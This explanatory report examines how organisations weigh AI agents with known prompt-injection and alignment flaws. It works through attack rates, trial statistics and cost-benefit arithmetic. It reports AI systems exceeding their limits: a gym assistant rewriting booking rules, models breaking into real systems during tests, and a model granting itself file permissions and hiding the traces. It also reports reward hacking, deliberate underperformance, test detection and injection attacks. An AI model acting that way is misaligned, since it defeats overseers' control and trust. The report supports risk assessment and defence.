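# Organisational reliance on AI systems with known security and alignment flaws

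## What a known flaw is and why organisations do not wait for a fix

Many organisations use AI systems that they know are unsafe in some particular way. For example, a company might have an AI agent read its incoming mail. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running code or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. This one sorts the inbox, drafts replies and books meetings, which saves the staff hours every day. The company also knows that a stranger can hide instructions in a message, and that the agent will sometimes follow them. No available update removes this weakness, so the company has to decide whether to keep the agent, and on what terms.

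OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the web-browsing agent that the company sells with ChatGPT, describes an attack of this kind. An attacking program that OpenAI had built for testing placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as an instruction, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

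### Security flaws, alignment flaws and ordinary errors

The mail agent has a known flaw, meaning a weakness that the developer or the deployer documented before the decision to use or keep the system. The developer is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it. Because documentation by the developer is enough, a flaw can be known even if nobody at the deployer has read the document that describes it.

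The flaw is also a security flaw because it lets an outsider make the system do what its owner does not want. Attackers exploit it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the model reads so that the model follows them.

An alignment flaw is a tendency of the model itself to act against the intentions of its developer or user, even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, highlighted a small example that ABC News had reported that August. An AI assistant asked to reserve gym classes altered the gym's booking system to book further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not put the customer back. Developers report such tendencies too, in system cards, which describe a model's tests, abilities and observed failures. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI recorded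 the model taking or attempting actions that the user had not asked for, though at low absolute rates.

Organisations already manage ordinary errors, such as a wrong date in a summary or an invented reference, by proofreading, sampling the output and comparing the error rate with a clerk's. These methods work poorly for the two flaws above. An attacker chooses the message and when to send it, so an agent's record on normal mail is a poor guide to how it will respond to a hostile message. The gym assistant was good at its job, so checking whether it had booked the class would not have revealed its flaw.

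The border between a misunderstanding and a tendency is not sharp, and a deployer looking at a single incident may be unable to tell which it shows. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, puts misread instructions under the same heading as an agent that switches off security updates because its task is to keep a system running without interruption.

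### Why nobody can patch prompt injection

Software companies fix most security flaws by changing the faulty code. In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why prompt injection is different. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares it with SQL injection, a much older attack that looks similar.

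Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, and may be able to read or change everything stored there. Parameterised queries solve this problem completely. The program first defines the command, with a gap for the surname, and then supplies the surname separately. The database engine treats whatever fills the gap as a value, never as a command.

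In the mail agent, the company's software writes an instruction, such as "summarise the unread messages", and adds the text of the messages to the same prompt. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). It computes which token is likely to come next, given everything before it, and repeats this for each new token. It applies the same rule to the company's tokens and the stranger's. The prompt has no equivalent of the gap in the parameterised query, so a sentence in an email that reads like an order can affect the output just as a real order does.

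Developers can train the model to prioritise the deployer's instructions, put tags around the foreign text, or run a detector over incoming mail. These defences make a successful attack less likely, but they leave the underlying mechanism in place, and none creates a boundary between the deployer's instructions and the foreign text. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" helps least, because an attacker can reword the order endlessly. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that whoever owns the risk should treat it as residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. His argument concerns current language models and does not prove that every future design will have the same flaw, but deployers have to choose among the models that exist.

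OpenAI reached the same view two weeks later. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is fairly credible because OpenAI was selling the agent in question.

Attacks have become much harder since then. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes an attacking model that the company trained against a range of defending models and then used to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The mail agent, however, faces indirect injections, which arrive inside content that the agent processes. These succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection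 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust again.

A public contest on a mail-reading agent gave an even better result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of rules against prompt injection, and try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison had expected otherwise and took this as a sign that the model developers' training works. But in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) also warned that the failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. OpenAI's own comparison supports the warning, because it suggests that a model that resists many people may still be vulnerable to an automated attacker. On one set of test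 scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human attackers found one in 13%.

Training on more attacks does not work like a patch either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They used two automated attack tools on the same small model; one found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three attacks that neither copy had met. At worst, attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers attribute this to attack tools repeating a working trick in new words, so that training fixes the same few weaknesses thousands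 of times. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but it weakens the case of any vendor who offers the number of attacks in its training as proof of safety.

In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Nothing published since contradicts Fogel. Attack success rates have fallen a long way, but no developer has announced a security boundary that prevents prompt injection.

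### Why training leaves alignment flaws behind

The obstacle to fixing alignment flaws lies in the training itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described two alignment failures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One was motivated reasoning. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and when they found evidence of a connection to the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing this. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, in this case solving the test.

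Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many practice tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is meant to measure what the developer wants, but sometimes it does so badly. If a model can get full marks by fooling the scoring program, or if a broken task can only be solved by cheating, training reinforces the cheating. Developers call this reward hacking. Anthropic found that defective tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

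Anthropic has not yet been able to find all the defects. When it froze its collection of training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Attempts at correction can go wrong in the same way, because they also rely on a score. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model had learned, among other things, to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty.

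To test the link, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its enclosure, attacked other parties' systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models did nothing comparable in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can produce serious misbehaviour and that cleaning up the training helps, but it does not establish what caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic offered the connection to reward hacking as a hypothesis, and added that the test set-up had contributed because someone had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. It also wrote that cheating in training is not the only source of such problems and that its models "are not perfectly aligned".

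### How many organisations already rely on AI

Organisations are adopting AI without waiting for these flaws to be fixed. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use every two weeks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes its figures for companies with 250 or more employees: 33% used AI in January 2026 and 42% by August, compared with 22% of all US businesses. The overall figure had reached 24.6% by the survey of 21 September to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Counting firms equally understates how many people work at firms that use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the previous winter, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, but the share was 32% when weighted by employment.

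Other sources give far higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them with the Census figure. Among US businesses whose payments pass through the finance company Ramp, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Many respondents worked for very large companies. None of these figures is specific to agents that read strangers' text and act on it, so they give at most an upper limit on how many organisations face the mail company's decision.

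They also measure use rather than benefit. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. An individual firm's agent may still save hours a day, but the overall result is a reason to ask any particular firm for its own evidence before accepting that it cannot do without the system.

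Public acknowledgement of AI's risks lags behind its adoption. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, 15% acknowledged misalignment and 85% acknowledged discrimination. The sample excludes several leading developers because they are not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions.

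### The four choices

An organisation that knows its AI system has a flaw can stop using the system, restrict it, accept the risk, or transfer the risk to someone else.

Stopping use of a flawed system is sometimes the right choice. David C wrote that where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The NCSC has since applied a similar test to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes it as saying that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. But stopping has drawbacks beyond the lost hours. The security consultant Chrisi Baetz told Williams (2026), in *Unpacking Prompt Injection*, that outright bans often push staff towards personal accounts, which the employer cannot monitor. This is one practitioner's experience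 rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a ban may leave the risk in place.

Restricting means keeping the system and adding compensating controls, which are safeguards that limit harm without removing the flaw. The mail company might let its agent draft replies but not send them. Some controls come from the developer. VentureBeat reported from the system card that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. The underlying model was equally vulnerable in both tests, and the 0.5% is residual risk. The Australian agency and its partners advise much tighter restrictions, with agents used only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Most company inboxes contain sensitive information, so a strict reading of that advice rules out the mail agent.

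Accepting the risk means that a named person records a decision to live with the risk that remains. Anyone who restricts a system but keeps it running also has to do this, because no restriction that leaves the agent useful eliminates the risk. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told Williams that a risk is acceptable when the organisation knows what a manipulated model could affect, how quickly staff would notice, and how fast they could shut it down. Willison is stricter and advises against any production system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

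Transferring the risk by contract or insurance moves the cost of a loss to a supplier or an insurer, though less of it than buyers may hope. Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, said that no vendor "can honestly promise to catch every injection" and that banks stay accountable when their agents fail (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). As a vendor, he has an obvious interest in leaving responsibility with the banks. Even a generous contract only pays out after the harm, so the mail company's customers would still have had their letters read by a stranger.

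## Finding out how often the flaw shows and how bad it can be

To choose among these options, the mail company needs to estimate how often its agent will fail and how much harm one failure could do. It can draw on system cards, developers' incident reports, outside evaluations and its own trials. None of these measures this agent on this company's mail over a full year, so someone has to judge how far each result applies.

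### What each source leaves out

System cards are the broadest source of this information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes findings from the company's internal use as well as from staged tests. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic found the model working around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. At that rate, an agent that produces 200,000 completions a year would do this fewer than 20 times. But the figure includes only what Anthropic's monitors caught in its own working environment.

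Attack rates also need to be interpreted carefully. TechRepublic noted that OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.6 measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. A deployer should also check which safeguards the testers had switched on, because safeguards changed the result for the browser agent running Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60.

Incident reports are a good guide to how severe a flaw's effects can be, because they describe real events, but a poor guide to frequency, because some incidents go undetected. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models breaking into outside systems, it first found three in about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in each run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth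 case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about Anthropic's records, but a deployer reading another vendor's short list of incidents should ask how thoroughly the vendor searched.

Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter the product, and they may try conditions that the developer did not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately left internet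 access on and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The mail company therefore cannot use the figure as its own failure rate, but it can learn from the incident what a similar model may do when a task gives it the means.

Only the company's own trial uses its own messages, tools and permissions. The trouble with such trials is usually their size.

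### How many clean runs are enough

If the company tries its agent on 500 messages and sees no failure, the failure rate may still be above zero, but the company can work out how high it might be.

If each run has the same probability r of failing, regardless of the results of other runs, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. The higher r is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians conventionally use a 5% threshold, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of r for which (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

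For an agent that will handle 200,000 tasks a year, the bound works out as follows.

| Clean runs in the trial | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 200,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

The last column gives an upper bound. An agent that passes 10,000 runs may never fail, but the trial cannot rule out 60 failures. To show a failure rate below 1 in 20,000, the company needs about 60,000 clean runs. If one failure occurs during those runs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the company needs roughly 95,000 runs in total with no second failure.

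Whether 10,000 clean runs are enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A business could put up with sixty badly worded drafts a year, but it might not survive sending sixty confidential letters to strangers.

The bound also holds only if the company's checks catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters most for alignment flaws like the gym assistant's, which a check on the finished task can miss.

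Independent trials are hard to get because testers tend to repeat the same few cases. Anthropic hired a vendor to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent ran in Auto Mode, in which a safety classifier replaces the human who would otherwise approve each action. No attack succeeded in the 720 runs, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But an attack that fails once in a scenario will probably fail there again. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the vendor had only 72 independent trials and the bound is about 4%.

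Even 4% was far too low for an attack outside the vendor's set. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), by a pseudonymous security researcher, reported success rates of 60–80% with an attack aimed at this product. The sample was small, so the exact percentage means little, but the gap between zero and a clear majority is too wide to be chance. The 3/n bound covers only future tasks that resemble the test tasks, and an attacker has every reason to send something different.

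### What an attacker gains by trying again

An attacker can also send the same thing many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a single hostile email will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just over 50% with 69 emails and 63% with 100.

A deployer can learn little from a success rate without knowing the number of attempts. Those attempts can also be spread across many victims. Anthropic pointed out in the Fable 5.1 card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and wait for AI agents to summarise it. At a 1% success rate, about ten of the agents would obey, and the attacker may not care whose they are.

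The same card contains some of the best recent figures broken down by number of attempts. They come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from these contests and ran them in 37 scenarios where the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

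| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

(The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is a rounded figure. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the last column uses that number.)

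Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models, with 9.2% of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts. Most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, and so does the way the agent works. Fable 5.1's failures came mostly from agents that operate a computer through its screen, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.0% for agents that call software tools directly. A mail company therefore has good reason to connect its agent directly to the mail server, if it can, instead of having it click through a browser.

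OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports how often each attempt succeeded in the company's own automated attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, so 0.21% succeeded, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time against Sol and 19% of the time against Astra. The improvement is large, but 19% is far too high for an agent that can empty a bank account. The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages are not comparable because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks from GPT-Red, the family of attackers used in this test, so the model may do worse against other kinds of attackers.

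Attempts are not really independent, which can make the formula err in either direction. Because it uses the average rate, it overestimates the success of an attacker who merely repeats an attack, since some scenarios resist every attempt while others give way quickly. This is why it overshoots for Opus 5 and Fable 5. The gap becomes much wider over many attempts. VentureBeat reported from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 that single attacks on a screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would put success after 200 attempts at practically 100%, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

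Gray Swan's published 1.0% attack success rate understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the attack. The company chose attacks that had worked across several models, so the figure measures reused attacks rather than ones tailored to the model being tested. Anthropic noted that models do worse when contestants have tailored attacks to them, and it left those models out of the comparison for fairness. Other benchmarks may also understate the risk. The security vendor PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around business tasks, is the only known one in which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results, but if its account is right, a buyer who consulted any other known benchmark would have seen a success rate of zero for that model.

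### Why a better-behaved model can carry more risk

The total harm an agent causes can rise even when its failure rate falls. Its expected harm over a year is the number of tasks it does, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. A better model lowers the failure rate, but its owner often responds by using it for more tasks and in ways that make the average failure more harmful.

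Suppose that the mail company's old agent handled 20,000 tasks a year and failed in 1 of every 1,000. It could only write drafts, so an average failure cost $500 in wasted time and apologies, and the year's 20 failures cost $10,000. The new agent fails in only 1 of every 5,000 tasks, so the company gives it all 200,000 of its tasks and lets it send messages and approve small refunds. An average failure now costs $2,000. With 40 failures a year, the expected harm is $80,000, eight times what it was before, even though the failure rate has fallen to a fifth of its old level.

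In its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had trained, by essentially all available measures. It also said that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released, as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic explained how both could be true by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for more dangerous climbs, and the extra danger can cancel out the extra care.

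Greater skill also increases the harm per failure, even if the model's permissions stay the same. In a small example from testing, recounted by Transformer, a user asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some code, which involved deleting files, but forgot to provide the tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead. A less capable model might have stopped at the missing tool, which would have given the user a chance to reconsider. In another case, an early version inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it was not supposed to touch, then removed the traces. Anthropic considered such behaviour very rare and thought it reflected attempts to finish the user's task, not a hidden goal. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not because of this behaviour.

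A newer model with a lower failure rate does less harm if the mail company keeps the workload and permissions as they were and the new agent's failures are no worse. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. A deployer with similar tasks could use Astra for nearly twice as many of them before the number of flags returned to its old level. It therefore makes sense to compare the old agent as the company uses it today with the new one as the company will use it in a year, when the staff have come to trust it.

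### How much an alignment assessment proves

All these calculations start from observed failures or their absence. They would be unreliable if the model behaved better when it detected a test. More runs would not help, because even 60,000 recognised tests without a failure are weak evidence of how the model behaves in real work.

Researchers have evidence that models often detect tests. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from Mythos Preview's behavioural tests. According to Transformer, the tools showed signs in about 29% of the transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested, although it hadn't said so in its visible reasoning. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, but testers can no longer assume that it will.

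Anthropic wrote in a risk update published with Mythos Preview that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. Part of its argument was that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model, one that consistently pursues aims in conflict with its developer's. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, disputes this part of the argument.

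How strongly a pass counts as evidence that a model is safe depends on how often the assessment catches misaligned models. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims of this kind, and assume that a model without them always passes. A pass lowers the observer's estimate to about 1% if the assessment catches nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 7% if it catches three in ten. Nobody can measure this detection rate directly without a supply of misaligned models that hide their aims as well as a real one would.

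OpenAI's tests of Astra partly support the critics. When researchers instructed the model to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it did so undetected. This does not show that Astra is inclined to underperform, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its caveats to state that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

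Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives three grounds besides its alignment assessment for thinking that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely. They are experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question. Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if this conclusion were wrong. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

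Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only to the extent that they do not share a weakness. Experience with earlier models partly depends on assessments of those models, which a skilled deceiver could also have passed. But it also includes a long period of public use without consistent defiance, which no laboratory test can supply. That evidence is weaker when a new model is much more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic said it therefore gave the argument from experience less weight for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also conceded that the errors it had found in its own training, monitoring and evaluation would be unacceptable in work on more capable models.

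The critics do not conclude that the models are too dangerous to use. Redwood's post argues that the assessments are not yet critical, because a model at the level of Mythos is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November system card, called such risk ratings "a function of vibes" but tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was low. On this view, the reassurance comes mainly from judgement about what current models can do, and it will weaken as models improve. The critics have the stronger argument on detection, since Anthropic has not shown how often it would catch a model that hides its aims. Anthropic's wider case for low risk is reasonable but depends more on judgement than on measurement.

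The mail company cannot settle this dispute, but it is less worried about a catastrophe than about the agent doing more than it was asked or obeying a stranger. A trial can reveal how often these failures happen. The company can make the trial harder to recognise as a test by replaying a copy of last month's real inbox, with hostile messages mixed in and all outgoing mail held back. A model can probably spot made-up customer emails more easily than real ones.

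## Weighing the benefit against the risk that remains

Once the mail company has estimated how often its agent fails, it can consider whether the agent is worth keeping. It needs to express the benefit and the expected harm in the same units, usually dollars per year. It also needs to know what share of failures get past its own safeguards, which it cannot learn by testing the model alone.

### The comparison in numbers

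The expected harm calculated for the old and new mail agents was the number of failures times the average harm of each. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put a further factor between the two, the probability that a failure goes on to cause harm at all. Adding up the losses over a year, and over every kind of failure, gives the basic comparison:

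net benefit = benefit − sum over kinds of failure of (failures per year × share not contained × cost)

A failure is contained if a person or a safeguard stops it before it does serious harm, for example, when a check on outgoing mail holds back a letter addressed to a stranger. The deployer has the most control over this middle factor. The mail company cannot retrain the model, but it can decide whether drafts are checked before they are sent.

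The figures in this example are invented. The agent does 200,000 tasks a year, each worth $15 to the company, for a total annual benefit of $3.0m. One task in 20,000 goes badly wrong, or ten a year. The company's safeguards contain 95% of these failures, but each contained failure still costs $5,000 to clean up. The other 5% cost $1m each. The company is considering restrictions that would reduce the benefit by 20% and cut the share of failures that go uncontained from 5% to 0.5%.

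| | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | $3,000,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Contained failures | 9.5 × $5,000 = $47,500 | 9.95 × $5,000 = $49,750 |
| Uncontained failures | 0.5 × $1m = $500,000 | 0.05 × $1m = $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $547,500 | $99,750 |
| Net benefit | $2,452,500 | $2,300,250 |
| Chance of at least one uncontained failure in a year | 39% | 5% |

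(If failures are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number. Here m is 0.5 without the restrictions and 0.05 with them.)

On average, the company is about $152,000 a year better off without the restrictions. Each year they cost $600,000 in lost benefit and $2,250 in extra clean-up, and they prevent 0.45 uncontained failures. They pay for themselves if an uncontained failure costs more than about $1.34m ($602,250 ÷ 0.45).

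It is hard to know which side of that line a real company is on. The trade publication Channel Dive reported a survey of 300 business decision-makers in which over 40% put the past year's cost of AI-related incidents at $2m or more. The survey came from WitnessAI, which sells AI security products, and the figures are yearly totals, not costs per incident. They suggest that a serious failure could plausibly cost $1m or $2m, and at $2m the restrictions are the better choice by nearly $300,000.

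The failure rate is just as uncertain. If the agent fails 14 times a year instead of ten, it is already worth more with the restrictions than without them. By the 3/n bound, even a trial of 10,000 runs without a failure would leave 60 failures a year possible. Without the restrictions, 60 failures would cost the company $3.29m, more than the whole benefit, whereas the restricted agent would still be worth about $1.8m. A company that is unsure of its failure rate therefore has an additional reason, not shown in the table, to restrict the agent.

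Estimates like these are more useful for comparing options than for forecasting losses. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) gives the same warning about its own agent risk scores. The estimates are also easy to manipulate. A manager who wants the agent approved without restrictions only has to enter the loss from an uncontained failure as $1m instead of $1.5m. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to agents, recommends declaring the loss figures and the decision rule before anyone reads the test results.

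The company could also restrict only some tasks. Applying its restrictions to every task loses money, because they cost $3 per task and save an average of $2.24 in expected losses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose intervening only where the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of intervening. They applied this rule to 1,000 records of a coding agent's work, using dollar values they had assigned to its actions. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%.

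If a tenth of the mail agent's tasks carried nine tenths of the uncontained risk, the company could restrict only those tasks. It would give up $60,000 of benefit, and the net would rise to about $2.80m, higher than in either column of the table. But an attacker can choose which tasks to target. Once the company restricts the dangerous tasks, attacks may move to the others, which would then carry a larger share of the risk.

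### Where the benefit figure comes from

The $15 benefit per task deserves as much scrutiny as the losses, because people can easily measure a benefit against the wrong alternative. In one well-documented case, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, used AI agents to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, a faster programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new program has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, said it took around $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

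If that team had consisted of five engineers costing $250,000 each per year (an assumption, since GitHub gave no such figure), it would have cost between $1.25m and $2.5m. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a rewrite of this size as one that "wasn't affordable before agents", so without agents GitHub would have kept the old program. The benefit is therefore what the faster program is worth to GitHub minus what it cost to make, not the amount saved on salaries. Those salaries are at best an upper limit on the program's worth, because a company that would not pay them presumably valued the rewrite at less.

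The $120,000 also excludes the work of Toub's teammates. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that they built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. Any faults in the unread code are part of the remaining risk. GitHub kept that risk manageable by replacing one component at a time. The work went through 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub also shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so users were running the new components long before it was complete.

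GitHub sells Copilot and has an interest in reporting success, but the benefit is large even on a sceptical reading. The mail company may not see a similar one. Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old version serves as a specification, so engineers can check whether the new one behaves the same way. There is no such specification for a good reply to a customer. The company would do better to compare similar weeks with and without the agent, and to count the time staff spend checking its drafts. At $30 an hour, two minutes of checking per task would reduce the benefit by $200,000 a year.

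### Losses that disappear in the average

The unrestricted agent's net benefit of $2.45m is an average, which no single year will match. In about six years out of ten, the company has no uncontained failure and earns roughly $2.95m. In three years out of ten it has exactly one and earns about $1.95m. In the remaining years, about one in eleven, it has two or more and earns less than $1m.

For a company that can pay $1m from its reserves, good and bad years even out. But if the first uncontained failure would bankrupt the company, the average is the wrong basis for its decision, because it would have no later good years to make up the loss. With the unrestricted agent, such a company would have a 39% chance of closing within a year and a 92% chance within five. The restrictions reduce the five-year figure to 22%, which is still too high for most owners.

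In August 2012, the trading company Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. By the time staff stopped it 45 minutes later, the firm had lost $440m and nearly exhausted its capital. Another company later acquired it. The software was conventional, but it acted faster than anyone could intervene, as an AI agent can. Srivastava and Sah use the case to estimate what better oversight would have saved. Their estimate is weak because they infer a 98% probability of failure from this single loss, which shows how large a loss can get but provides very little evidence of how likely it was.

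A deployer can prepare for such a loss without knowing its probability. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, separates expected loss from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. The organisation describes the scenario and must answer whether it would survive, even if its expected loss is low. For the mail company, the scenario might be a single hostile email that makes the agent forward the whole archive before anyone notices.

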